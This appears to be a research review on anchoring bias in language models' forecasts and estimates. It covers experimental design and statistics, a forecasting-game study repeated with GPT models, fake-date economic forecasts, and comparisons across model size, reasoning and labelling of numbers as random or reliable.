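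Repeated runs can show that a model's answer to one question shifts, but no number of them can show that the model anchors on forecasting questions in general. Lou and Sun ran a significance test on each question separately, treating the 30 runs per condition as the sample, and some of their p-values were as small as 10⁻⁵⁷. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) The p-values are this small because the repeats are nearly identical. They are strong evidence about that model's answer to that exact prompt, but almost no evidence about its answers to other questions.

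To generalize beyond the questions tested, the experimenter should average the forecasts for each question under each anchor, subtract the low-anchor average from the high-anchor average, and treat the resulting differences, one per question, as the data. Suppose 60 questions with ten runs per anchor give an average difference of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 12 points across questions. The standard error is 12 ÷ √60, or 1.55 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points. Because the interval includes zero, the evidence for anchoring is suggestive but not conclusive.

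Suppose the experimenter instead uses the run-to-run standard deviation of 6 points and treats 600 forecasts per anchor as independent. The standard error falls to 0.35 points, and the same 3-point average shift seems far too large to be random variation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one model aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are, because they share the same parameters and training.

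Tests of language models often understate their standard errors. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library for such tests, notes that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same question. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40–60% too small.

Using the same questions for both anchors makes the experiment much more sensitive. If forecasts vary across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, giving the high anchor to one set of 60 questions and the low anchor to another 60 would produce a standard error of about 5.5 points, compared with 1.55 when both anchors use the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using question-level differences to compare two models for the same reason.

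In the 60-question example, most of the uncertainty comes from differences between questions. Doubling the runs to 20 per anchor would reduce the standard error only from 1.55 to 1.53 points, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it to 1.10. An experimenter with unlimited questions and a fixed budget would do best to run each prompt once on as many questions as possible. But unresolved questions that opened after a model's training cutoff are scarce, and repeated runs make it possible to measure the noise floor, catch erratic answers and see which questions' forecasts moved.

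Jhang and Kaplan both calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap, resampling whole questions. In the example, a program would draw 60 questions at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs of each question together. It would calculate the average shift, repeat the draw and calculation several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. If several questions concern the same event, such as an election, the program should draw them as a group because their shifts are likely to be correlated.

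The models in an experiment are rarely a random sample, so results for six models describe only those six. Ranking them by their anchoring indices is also risky. Röseler (2024) reports a meta-analysis in which most tasks that score individual people's susceptibility to anchoring had very low reliability. A ranking of models could be more stable because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times, but the ranking would need to be similar on a second set of questions before anyone relied on it.

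### When a test finds no shift

A statistically insignificant result does not show that the anchor had no effect, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the common rule of thumb that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. For the single airline question with ten runs per anchor, that is about 7.5 points, so the test would usually miss an anchoring index of 0.05. Jhang found no significant anchoring on random numbers in two of the models tested, but warns that this does not show the effect is negligible.

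An experimenter who wants to show that a shift is negligible first has to say how large a shift would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises choosing this smallest effect size of interest on practical grounds before seeing the data. Jhang set it at an anchoring index of 0.10. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a threshold of 5 percentage points to decide whether models performed equivalently on 62 questions, then repeated the analysis with 3 and 7 points to check whether the threshold affected the conclusion.

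An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects of that size in both directions. They do if the 90% confidence interval for the average shift lies entirely between the two limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

The invented results below use a limit of 4 points in either direction, which equals an index of 0.05 when the anchors are 80 points apart. The differences again have a standard deviation of 12 points across questions.

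| Questions | Average shift | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 point | −4.5 to 6.5 | Inconclusive |
| 60 | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.6 | Too small to matter |
| 500 | 3 points | 2.1 to 3.9 | Real, but too small to matter |
| 60 | 8 points | 5.4 to 10.6 | Large enough to matter |

The first two rows would both be "not significant" in an ordinary significance test, but only the second is evidence that the anchor can be ignored.

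Choosing the limits after seeing the data weakens a claim of equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports the narrowest limits that its data satisfy, and describes them as bounds on the effect rather than proof of equivalence. Where the bounds are very wide, it treats the result as inconclusive.

An average near zero can also hide real effects that cancel out, as *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out for simulations of human behaviour. If a model moved 8 points towards the anchors on half the questions and 8 points away on the other half, the average would be zero but the question-level differences would be widely spread. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 6 points and ten runs per anchor, noise alone would give those differences a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so a standard deviation of 8 points or more would mean that the anchors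 were affecting individual forecasts.

### How much depends on the set-up

These calculations all describe the uncertainty within one experimental set-up, and another reasonable set-up might give a different answer. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, using nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families. Some versions had a system prompt that gave the model a human-like persona, some had one that offered it an incentive, and others had no system prompt. The resulting anchoring indices extended well above and below the typical range for people, 0.3 to 0.6.

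Because the results vary so much, even an apparent robustness check can mislead. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could select three models from different families that all anchored and report consistent evidence of a human-like bias. The report would be accurate for those three models, but most other combinations would give different results.

The range probably overstates how much the models' behaviour varied. Each index came from a single question, and some combinations used anchors at the shortest distance, where a small chance difference between answers can produce a large index. There were also only 1,215 experimental conditions, because applying two outlier rules doubled the number of combinations. Even so, readers of a study that reports only one combination can't tell whether its index reflects the model, the wording or noise.

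Vaccaro proposes registering every combination in advance, along with the rule for summarising them, and then reporting every result. Testing the airline protocol's five insertions on six models would give 30 tests, and one or two would probably be significant at the 5% level even if no model anchored. Yang and Jhang both adjusted their significance thresholds for the number of tests, and an anchoring experiment of this size should do the same.

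## Do models shift when the question is about a future event?

On numeric questions about future events, GPT models from 2023 and 2024 gave higher forecasts after a high number than after a low one. But most of those numbers carried some information, so part of the shift was reasonable. Nobody appears to have published a test of irrelevant numbers on binary questions. The main evidence comes from questions in a mobile game, which researchers put first to people and later to language models.

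### A forecasting game played by people

In mid-2018, Yasseri and Reher ran an experiment in Play the Future, an app whose players predict everyday quantities such as temperatures, share prices and flight times, and earn points for accuracy. The 549 players made about 13,000 predictions on 62 questions without knowing they were in an experiment.

Each question came with a hint that every player saw. To unlock a second hint, a player had to spend a "key", which the app renewed for free every four hours. The second hint contained a low number for one randomly assigned group and a high number for the other. Players who didn't unlock it served as the control group. There were three kinds of question:

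| Kind of question | Example | Shared hint | Low second hint | High second hint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts as second hints (42 questions) | Tesla's share price next Tuesday | $334.34 | $326.00 | $343.55 | $310.86 |
| Invented predictions as second hints (12) | Sotheby's share price on Tuesday | $59.06 | $57.81 | $60.31 | $55.84 |
| Irrelevant shared hint (8) | Upvotes for a post in Reddit's UFO forum | 101,000 | 0 | 107 | 0 |

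In the Tesla question, the shared hint was the price at 1 PM the previous Tuesday, and the second hints were that day's low and high. In the Sotheby's question, the second hint was a prediction by "Sally", supposedly a member of the app's team. Yasseri and Reher made up her predictions, choosing values that looked realistic. In the UFO question, the shared hint was the forum's number of subscribers, and the second hints were the lowest and highest numbers of upvotes among its last ten posts.

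An average of 219 players answered each of the 42 factual questions, and about 58 of them had unlocked the second hint. The low and high groups gave significantly different answers on every question but one, which was borderline (p = 0.05). The anchoring index averaged 0.61 across all the questions. The invented predictions moved players further than the true facts did, and players who saw the same prediction agreed more closely with one another.

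Yasseri and Reher included the eight irrelevant hints to check whether players were just copying the first number they saw. They mostly weren't, and people guessing the upvotes for a single post did not give answers near 101,000.

Players' susceptibility to the hints did not differ significantly by how much they used the app (p = 0.15), their past accuracy (p = 0.15) or their gender (p = 0.35), though moderate differences remain possible.

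Yasseri and Reher acknowledge that players who chose to unlock the second hint may have valued it more. This doesn't make the comparison between low and high hints unfair, because players chose before they knew which number they would get. But the index describes people who wanted more information and gave something up to get it, whereas a language model is given both hints without choosing.

### The same questions put to GPT models

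Lou and Sun gave the game's questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a paper from December 2024 that has since appeared in a journal. OpenAI released these models in 2023 and 2024, and they are far weaker than current ones, so the results are best read as history. The control prompt contained the shared hint, and the other two prompts added either the low or the high second hint. Each model answered each prompt 30 times at a temperature of 0.8. (Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 it nearly always picks the likeliest one.)

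The models nearly always gave higher forecasts with the high hint than with the low one. Lou and Sun report 162 differences between the two forecasts, 54 per model, and only 11 went in the opposite direction. Their chart seems to show 14, which is still less than a tenth of the total. If the hints had had no effect, differences in the two directions would have been about equally common.

The average anchoring index for GPT-4 was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the people in the original experiment. When the second hint was a prediction from a named "expert" like Sally, the models' forecasts followed it almost completely. The table below converts these indices into differences between forecasts on three of the questions. Because the indices are averages, the differences illustrate their size and are not measured results.

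| Question | Difference between hints | Difference between forecasts at 0.45 | At 0.61 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's share price | $17.55 | $7.90 | $10.71 | $17.55 |
| Sotheby's share price | $2.50 | $1.13 | $1.53 | $2.50 |
| Length of a flight from Toronto to Paris | 28 minutes | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 28 minutes |

These results don't show that GPT-4 was less biased than people. The players could check a weather forecast or a share price before answering, which Yasseri and Reher did not control for, while the models had only the prompt and what they had learned in training. A forecaster with less information of its own should rely more on the hints. The players had also chosen to see the second hint. These differences could skew the comparison in either direction, and nobody has measured their effect.

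Lou and Sun's main advance over earlier work was using more questions. They describe an experiment by Nguyen (2024) that also found anchoring in language models' forecasts but used only five questions, all financial. Five questions are too few to support a general claim. Even if all five forecasts moved towards the anchors, chance alone would produce that result one time in 32.

### How much of the shift was reasonable

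Most of the hints were past values or forecasts, so on some questions a perfectly rational forecaster would also have had an anchoring index of about 0.45. The same index would indicate a serious error if the hints had been random numbers.

One question asked for the number of passes in the World Cup match between Brazil and Belgium, which was 927. Both groups got the hint that another match had 850 passes. The second hint gave the number in a third match, which was 627 for one group and 1,012 for the other. Someone who knew nothing else about football could reasonably average the two hints, which gives about 739 with the low second hint and 931 with the high one. These forecasts differ by half the distance between the low and high hints, so the index is 0.5 even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A forecaster who already knew how many passes to expect should give the hints less weight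 and would have a lower index.

The weather questions are similar. For the temperature in Amsterdam at noon on a Saturday, the shared hint was the previous Saturday's 61°F. The second hint was either the low of 56°F or the high of 81°F from the official forecast for the day being predicted. Noon is usually nearer to the day's high than to its low, so a forecaster who sees 81°F should expect a much warmer day than the previous Saturday. Answers of 74°F after seeing the high and 63°F after seeing the low would be sensible and give an index of 0.44. The temperature turned out to be 73°F. Yasseri and Reher also used forecasts this way for San Jose, London, Pretoria and Paris, and in all five cities the temperature fell between the forecast low and high.

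On other questions, the hint gives a player much less reason to change an estimate. A player who knows that Tesla's shares cost $334.34 at 1 PM last Tuesday learns almost nothing about next Tuesday's price from a hint that they touched $326.00 or $343.55 on the same day. If traders could predict the price from such a figure, they would already have bought or sold on it, so the rational index is close to zero. The same applies to the questions about Amazon, Macy's and Pirelli shares and to two about exchange rates, which used the same kind of hint.

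The second hint about Taylor Swift's YouTube channel should also have had little effect. The shared hint was the channel's average daily views over the past 30 days, about 4.95 million, and the second was the smallest or largest daily figure from the past 14 days. The average already included those days, and the second figure was clearly not typical because it was described as the "smallest" or "largest".

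The justified index therefore ranges from almost zero to about 0.5 across the questions, so an average over all of them can't show how much of GPT-4's 0.45 was anchoring. The questions about share prices and exchange rates come closest to a test with irrelevant numbers. Each model's index for those questions alone would be more useful than the overall average.

They also help with the invented predictions. A model can't know that Sally doesn't exist, and someone who works for a forecasting game might know something about the weather or how quickly a new music video gains views. For the temperature in London, the invented predictions were 20°C and 24°C, the previous week's temperature was 16°C, and the outcome was 23°C, so either prediction would have improved on the previous week's value. But near-total following is hard to defend on the four of the 12 questions in this group that were about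 share prices or an exchange rate. Hardly anyone can predict a share price a week ahead well enough to justify adopting their number outright, and Sally's two predictions for Sotheby's were about 2% above and 2% below the previous week's price.

One of the 12 questions isn't a clean test of invented predictions, because the two groups' hints differed in source as well as size. It asked how many people would present at an Apple event. One group saw a prediction of 8, and the other saw the previous year's true figure, 12.

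The eight questions with an irrelevant hint don't provide the missing test. In the UFO question, the irrelevant number, 101,000, appeared in both the low and the high version, so subtracting one forecast from the other removes any effect it had. The numbers that differed, 0 and 107, were the most relevant figures in the prompt.

Some of these eight hints were relevant to their questions. The hint for a question about delayed flights in the Asia-Pacific region was the worldwide total for the previous Wednesday, 21,994, which is a rough upper limit on the answer. The hint for a question about the 45th finisher in a half-length Ironman race in Canada was the winner's time from a different race over the same distance, which is a rough lower limit.

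### Did the models already know the outcomes?

The outcomes dated from 2018, well before the training data of all three GPT models ended, so for the models these were questions about past events written in the future tense. A model might remember Tesla's share price on 3 July 2018 or the number of songs at a Celine Dion concert in Tokyo, but it is unlikely to have memorised the number of words in one of the City of Vancouver's tweets.

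This kind of leakage would make anchoring look weaker, so it can't explain why the forecasts moved toward the hints. But it makes the size of the index hard to interpret, since the average may combine small shifts on a few questions whose outcomes the model remembered with larger shifts on the others.

Many of the questions also give a weekday but no year, because the players were answering them that same week. Unless the prompt supplied a date, a model would have no way to identify which week's weather or prices a question was about, and the hints would be its best evidence. A current model answering a question about next month would usually have much more information.

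### Objections from the published reviews

Three academics reviewed Lou and Sun's paper on the open-review site Qeios in 2025. The most critical review was by Meltem Aksoy, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Dortmund. Aksoy (2025) objected that Lou and Sun had run significance tests on dozens of questions without correcting for the number of tests, which produces some false positives. Aksoy also thought they had treated differences in the expected direction as evidence of bias without always showing that each was significant.

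The first objection is correct but doesn't undermine the main result. The usual correction for 162 tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0003, and some of Lou and Sun's p-values were far smaller than that. A more serious problem is that those p-values came from repeated answers to the same question.

For the same reason, the second objection seems mistaken, or at least too strict. When one model answers many questions, a consistent direction across them is better evidence than a small p-value on any one. The 11 differences in the wrong direction fell on at most 11 of the 54 questions, so at least 43 questions had none on any of the three models.

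Aksoy also criticized the temperature of 0.8, which adds random variation. This variation could hide a shift, but it is unlikely to create one in the same direction on nearly every question. It was also small for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The claim that stronger models are more susceptible to anchoring faces a more damaging objection. Tăbușcă (2025), in a favourable review, treated the claim as one of the paper's important findings. Aksoy pointed out that GPT-4's answers varied less, and that a consistent model isn't necessarily a more biased one. Suppose a hint moves two models' average forecasts by $1 each. If the first model's answers have a standard deviation of $2 over 30 runs, the shift is 1.9 standard errors and just misses significance. If the second model's answers have a standard deviation of $0.20, it is 19 standard errors. Counting significant results would make the second model look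 far more susceptible although both moved by the same amount, so a fair comparison needs the size of the shift on each question.

Aksoy and O'Sullivan (2025) and the third reviewer both noted that the experiment used one set of questions and a few models, all from OpenAI. Later experiments tested newer models from several companies, but mostly on factual questions.

### Changing the date in an economic forecast

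A test of economic forecasts at the Bank of Russia provides some indirect evidence on more recent models. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked whether a model can forecast from a past date without using its knowledge of what happened next. They changed the date in the prompt and kept the economic statistics the same.

One prompt, dated 15 May 2005, gives the US central bank's interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). The model has to forecast the interest rate a year later. A second prompt gives the same figures but is dated 15 February 2030, and the forecast is for February 2031. Both prompts instruct the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the statistics provided. If a model followed this instruction and the date itself had no effect on its forecasts, it would give the same range of forecasts for both prompts.

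Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 starting dates between 2005 and 2025, with forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. They collected 100 forecasts per prompt from each of three open-weight models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1). None of the models passed, because for every model and variable, the forecasts with real and fake dates differed significantly on at least some starting dates, even after a strict correction for the number of tests.

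The largest differences were for statistics from the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the statistics of November 2008, all three models gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one. Their explanations usually described the figures as the start of a recession when the date was 2008, and emphasised inflation risk more when it was 2030. Given the statistics of May 2021, the models forecast higher growth under the real date because they treated the figures as part of a recovery from the pandemic.

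The models' mistake was to use information despite instructions in the prompt to ignore it. These shifts are not anchoring, because the date was highly informative to models trained on text about 2008 and 2021.

Eliseev and Seleznev also ran a supplementary check that is closer to a test of irrelevant numbers. They moved the knowledge cutoff to 15 August 2025, near the models' release dates, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The models knew nothing about those future years, so choosing 2030 or 2033, for example, should have made no difference. They ran the check with statistics from five historical dates, which gives 15 combinations of statistics and forecast variable for each model.

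The forecasts were similar for most future dates, and the differences, though not zero, were mostly smaller than those between real and fake dates. Eliseev and Seleznev counted the combinations in which at least a tenth of the future dates gave p-values of 0.001 or less. There were none for Kimi-K2, three for DeepSeek-V3.1 and seven for Qwen3.

In one of the inflation forecasts, most of the difference in Qwen3's answers came from cases where it declined to give a forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev had kept such answers in the data, some of them recorded as 0.0. In two of the growth forecasts, the answers depended on the month, which is odd because the prompt asked for growth compared with a year earlier, a measure that largely removes seasonal patterns.

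Eliseev and Seleznev note that a model might react to particular numbers in a prompt, such as even-numbered years or years that are common in science fiction. Their check is consistent with a small effect of this kind, but it can't establish anchoring because it detects changes in the distribution of forecasts in any direction, and a forecast of a 3% interest rate can't sensibly move "towards" 2033. The result is more relevant to the sandwich version of the airline prompt, in which the number has the wrong units, than to a comparison question. It suggests that a number with the wrong units usually has little effect on a numeric forecast, with exceptions that depend on the model.

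### The missing test on binary questions

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that inserts irrelevant numbers into binary questions from Metaculus, Polymarket or ForecastBench and measures how much the models' probabilities change. This is surprising, because such questions are the standard way to evaluate language-model forecasters.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) comes close to testing whether anchors shift forecasts of future events. It introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives models prediction-market data along with other sources and asks for probabilities. Most models' forecasts were close to the market's. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market fairly closely over the whole range of probabilities, while Llama 4 Scout rarely gave extreme probabilities even when the market's were near 0% or 100%. But a market price is informative, so agreement with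 it doesn't show how a model would respond to a false price, let alone to a random number.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* included a warning against anchoring among the prompts it tried on probability forecasts. This tested a countermeasure, but it can't show whether the models were anchoring in the first place, because the questions weren't asked with both a high and a low version of some number.

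In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave models evidence from after their training cutoffs and compared their revisions with those of human forecasters. The models often moved in the right direction but by much too little. A model that underreacts to news could easily still overreact to a random number. The news was relevant text that the model had to interpret, whereas an anchor such as 86% is already in the form of an answer, and the model could simply drift towards it.

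The game results are a weak guide to the results of the missing experiment. A player's hints were on the same scale as the answer and made up most of the information in the prompt. A tournament bot reads many paragraphs of news, which should weaken the influence of any one figure, and most of the figures are not probabilities. But the prompt may include a single percentage, such as a poll result or a commentator's guess, in the same form as the bot's answer. The closest equivalent in the game is Sally's prediction, which the GPT models followed almost completely.

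## How strongly do models follow a number that tells them nothing, and why?

In most experiments with irrelevant numbers, models estimate facts, such as the number of fjords in Norway. A small shift in these estimates may mean only that the model learned the answers in training. Its forecasts could shift much more, because it can't have learned the outcomes of future events.

The results depend heavily on the model. Forecasts from leading commercial models from late 2026 barely moved in response to numbers that the prompt described as random. Forecasts from small models and models from 2024 moved more, although some of the largest figures for these models are too noisy to trust.

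### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for general-knowledge quantities and for quantities concerning invented commodities, about which it had no information. Bose collected 150 to 160 results in each condition and reported the median anchoring index.

The median index was exactly 0 on the general-knowledge questions. On the invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. The index rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01, when the model was told that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias. Describing the model as warm and cooperative, or as skeptical and independent-minded, made little difference.

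The same model can therefore appear unaffected by anchors or follow them completely, depending on the question. Neither result is a clean measure of bias, because a model that can already answer the question doesn't need the anchor, and when the quantity is invented, the anchor is the only information available. Bose points out that adopting the anchor may be rational in the second case, though this wouldn't hold if the prompt said the number was random. In 3–4% of the results on invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

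Forecasting questions usually fall between these extremes. A model asked whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month knows a lot about the bank, but not what it will decide. Bose concludes that gpt-oss-120B doesn't partly rely on anchors the way people do when they know a little about a quantity. The experiment can't establish this, because it included no questions that the model knew only a little about, which are the most important kind for forecasting. Bose acknowledges that these questions still need testing.

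The median could also be 0 even if nearly half of the general-knowledge answers had shifted towards the anchor. But Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that tested eight models for eleven biases and also found weak anchoring on factual quantities. For most of the biases in that study, the wording of the prompt contributed more uncertainty than random variation between runs did.

### The same number labelled random or reliable

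The best evidence on current models comes from Jhang, who told models that the same anchors came from either a random-number generator or a "reliable reference source". Jhang used 50 factual questions, 30 from the SynAnchors set and 20 new ones, with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low. All tools, including search, were switched off.

The table gives the logarithmic anchoring index for each label, with 95% intervals in brackets. The second column comes from the screening for known answers, in which each model answered ten separate trial questions twice without an anchor.

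| Model | Known answers in screening | Index, "random" number | Index, "reliable" number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
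| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

The high anchor was always 2.25 times the low one. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the index of 0.02 means its estimates were about 1.5% higher after the high random number than after the low one. When the prompt described the same numbers as reliable, they were about 49% higher.

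Questions whose answers a model already knows could mask anchoring on the rest, and the screening gives a rough idea of how much. If Sonnet 5.5 knew the answers to 70% of the 50 questions and ignored the random numbers on those, its small average shift would come entirely from the other 30%. The index for that 30% would be about 0.06, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.3, and an index of 0.3 would be a serious problem in forecasting.

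The results for "reliable" numbers make this less likely. Under the same assumption, Sonnet's index for reliable numbers would have to be about 1.6 on the questions it didn't know, which means its answers would be much further apart than the anchors. More plausibly, the model also changed some answers it could have got right without help. If so, its answers could be influenced, but random numbers still had almost no effect on them. The same argument applies to GPT-6.1 Sol, whose index would have to be about 2.1. These calculations are rough because the screening used only ten questions, which weren't the ones in the main experiment.

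The argument doesn't work for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, which hardly moved for either kind of number, perhaps because it could already answer the questions correctly. Its interval for random numbers lies entirely between zero and 0.10, the smallest index that Jhang considered meaningful. If the effect is real, it raises estimates by about 3% when the anchor more than doubles.

Labelling a number as random seems to make a large difference for the top two models in the table. But irrelevant numbers in real forecasting prompts, such as an unrelated percentage in a news article, seldom come with a label. Jhang's results suggest that these models can disregard a number when they are told it is random, but don't show how well they recognise an irrelevant number on their own.

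The index of 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is weak evidence that the model follows random numbers almost completely, because the interval includes both no effect and an effect more than twice as large. The result for reliable numbers is another reason for doubt, because the two averages, taken literally, would mean that Qwen3-8B follows random numbers and moves away from reliable ones.

Noise is a better explanation. Jhang's main analysis used one answer per prompt, and small models sometimes make enormous errors about unfamiliar quantities. If a model's answers to one question after the high and low anchors differ by a factor of a million, the index for that question is about 17, which adds 0.34 to the average over 50 questions. The width of Qwen3-8B's interval implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 across questions, so at least a few pairs of answers must have differed by very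 large factors.

The figure of 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b is no more informative. It is similar to the commercial models' figures, but its interval runs from almost complete movement away from the anchors to almost complete following. When Jhang had the model give five weighted estimates instead of one, the interval narrowed and the index was 0.20 (0.03 to 0.42). Because that format changes the task, the result doesn't show how the model responds to an ordinary request, but it is a reason not to count gpt-oss-120b among the resistant models.

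AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues published in August 2026, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them into the prompt in several ways. Jhang calls it the earlier work most relevant to the experiment's design.

### Model size and reasoning

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, which introduced the SynAnchors questions, used two methods from psychology to compare 11 models released up to 2025. In semantic priming, the model answers a comparison question before giving an estimate. For example, it might be asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. In numerical priming, an unrelated sentence comes before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

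There were 60 questions of the first kind and 40 of the second. DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, drafted the questions, and human annotators selected from them and checked the true values. The researchers collected 100 answers per condition for most models and removed the highest and lowest 15%.

They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low groups differed significantly and the index was above 0.4, near the bottom of the usual human range. For the unrelated sentences, they required a significant difference and an average relative change of more than 20% from the answers without the sentence. The table shows nine of the models.

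| Model | Average index, comparison question | Anchored, comparison question | Anchored, unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
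| Qwen3, 235 billion, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

The unrelated sentences affected the larger models much less than the smaller ones. The effect of comparison questions was less closely related to model size. GPT-4o mini had about the same index as the smallest Qwen model, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral had one of the highest. For every model in the table with more than a billion parameters, comparison questions produced a larger share of anchored questions than unrelated sentences did. In models, as in people, a comparison question seems to have a stronger effect than a number that is merely present.

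The two reasoning models had the lowest indices on comparison questions, but GPT-4o's was only slightly higher. With unrelated sentences, the percentages correspond to two anchored questions for Qwen3, five for GPT-4o and six for DeepSeek-R1. Differences of this size could easily come from the choice of questions.

The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of reasoning from that of size. Every model was prompted to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, so the ordinary models had little chance to reason, while the reasoning models could think before answering. The reasoning models were also among the largest in the comparison. Jhang cites a 2025 study by Takenami and colleagues that also found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations, which makes it more plausible that reasoning reduces anchoring.

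The measures probably overstate how much the models anchored, especially the small models. The index for comparison questions ignores the direction of the shift, and the prompts didn't say that the anchors were arbitrary. Some questions asked for a preference or a bargaining position. Jhang reviewed the 60 comparison questions for reuse and found that 19 had no factual answer.

The test with unrelated sentences also ignores direction. If a model normally estimates that a pelican weighs 8 kg but consistently says 6 kg after reading about the slot machine, the 25% change counts as anchoring, even though the answer has moved away from 114. A model whose answers vary a lot between runs can also pass the 20% threshold by chance, and only the significance test guards against this. With 100 pairs of answers, that test can detect very small shifts, including those caused by the extra words. There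 was no version of the sentence without a number to separate the effect of the words from that of the number. Small models often give erratic answers, which could account for part of the difference between them and the larger ones.

*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) found a lower anchoring index for GPT-4o, 0.13, in a pricing test. The newer GPT-4.5 scored 0.06, and the remaining models gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor. The test ran each condition 20 times but used only one pricing scenario, so the identical answers don't show how those models would respond to a different prompt.

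### Tests with no fact to recall

A few small experiments are closer to forecasting because the model can't retrieve the answer and has to make a judgement or calculate a probability. In one, Imperatrice and colleagues ran a sentencing test on Jev, the model that returns choices instead of text. They based it on a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues, in which experienced legal professionals gave different sentences for the same crime depending on a throw of dice.

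Jev's average sentence for shoplifting also changed with the dice sum in the prompt. A dice roll gives no information about a shoplifter, so the rational explanation for Bose's results on invented quantities doesn't apply here. But the average sentence didn't rise steadily with the dice sum, so a simple pull towards the number doesn't fully describe the result.

The same researchers also gave Jev nine short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. It chose the right option in all 500 attempts at each puzzle, with average confidence above 85% on every one. A model can evidently avoid well-known reasoning traps and still react to an irrelevant number. Jev doesn't write out its reasoning, so the result may not apply to forecasters that do.

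Jhang ran a pilot using probability problems about a mixture of two groups. For example, if 60% of applicants come from a group with a 50% success rate and 40% from a group with a 30% rate, the overall chance of success is 42%. The prompts also contained an irrelevant high or low number. When GPT-4o mini gave several weighted estimates on a scale from 0 to 100, its answers were 3.27 points higher with the high anchors than with the low ones. On a scale from 0 to 13, the difference fell to the equivalent of 0.87 points.

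Both figures come from only four problems, too few to show that either shift is real or that the scale made a difference. For comparison, a shift of 3.27 points between anchors 80 points apart would give an index of 0.04. Forecasting probably leaves more room for an anchor to have an effect, because forecasters have to weigh incomplete evidence, while these problems have exact answers that follow from the numbers given.

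The change of scale might stop a model from copying, because an irrelevant 86% is a valid answer to a question about probability but not on a scale from 0 to 13. Jhang followed up this idea in a larger preregistered experiment, which asked four models to update a probability given a test result. When the problems gave percentages and the scale ran from 0 to 100, 31% of responses matched a percentage in the problem. With a scale from 0 to 13, about 1% did.

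However, the average error rose by 6.8 percentage points on the smaller scale. The percentages in these problems were relevant evidence, such as the accuracy of the test, so repeating one isn't the same mistake as following a random number. Jhang notes that matches might have fallen because the models copied less, or because the new scale had a different set of convenient answers. The experiment therefore can't show that copying causes anchoring, but it does show that models often answer probability questions with a number from the prompt.

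### Confidence and the direction of the anchor

In Owusu and Feldman's experiments, a model's confidence in its answer affected anchoring more than the answer's correctness did. Models could resist an anchor even when they were confidently wrong, so knowing the right answer does not fully explain resistance. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, on which both also worked, interprets this pattern as a failure of robustness that depends on how strongly a model favours its current answer.

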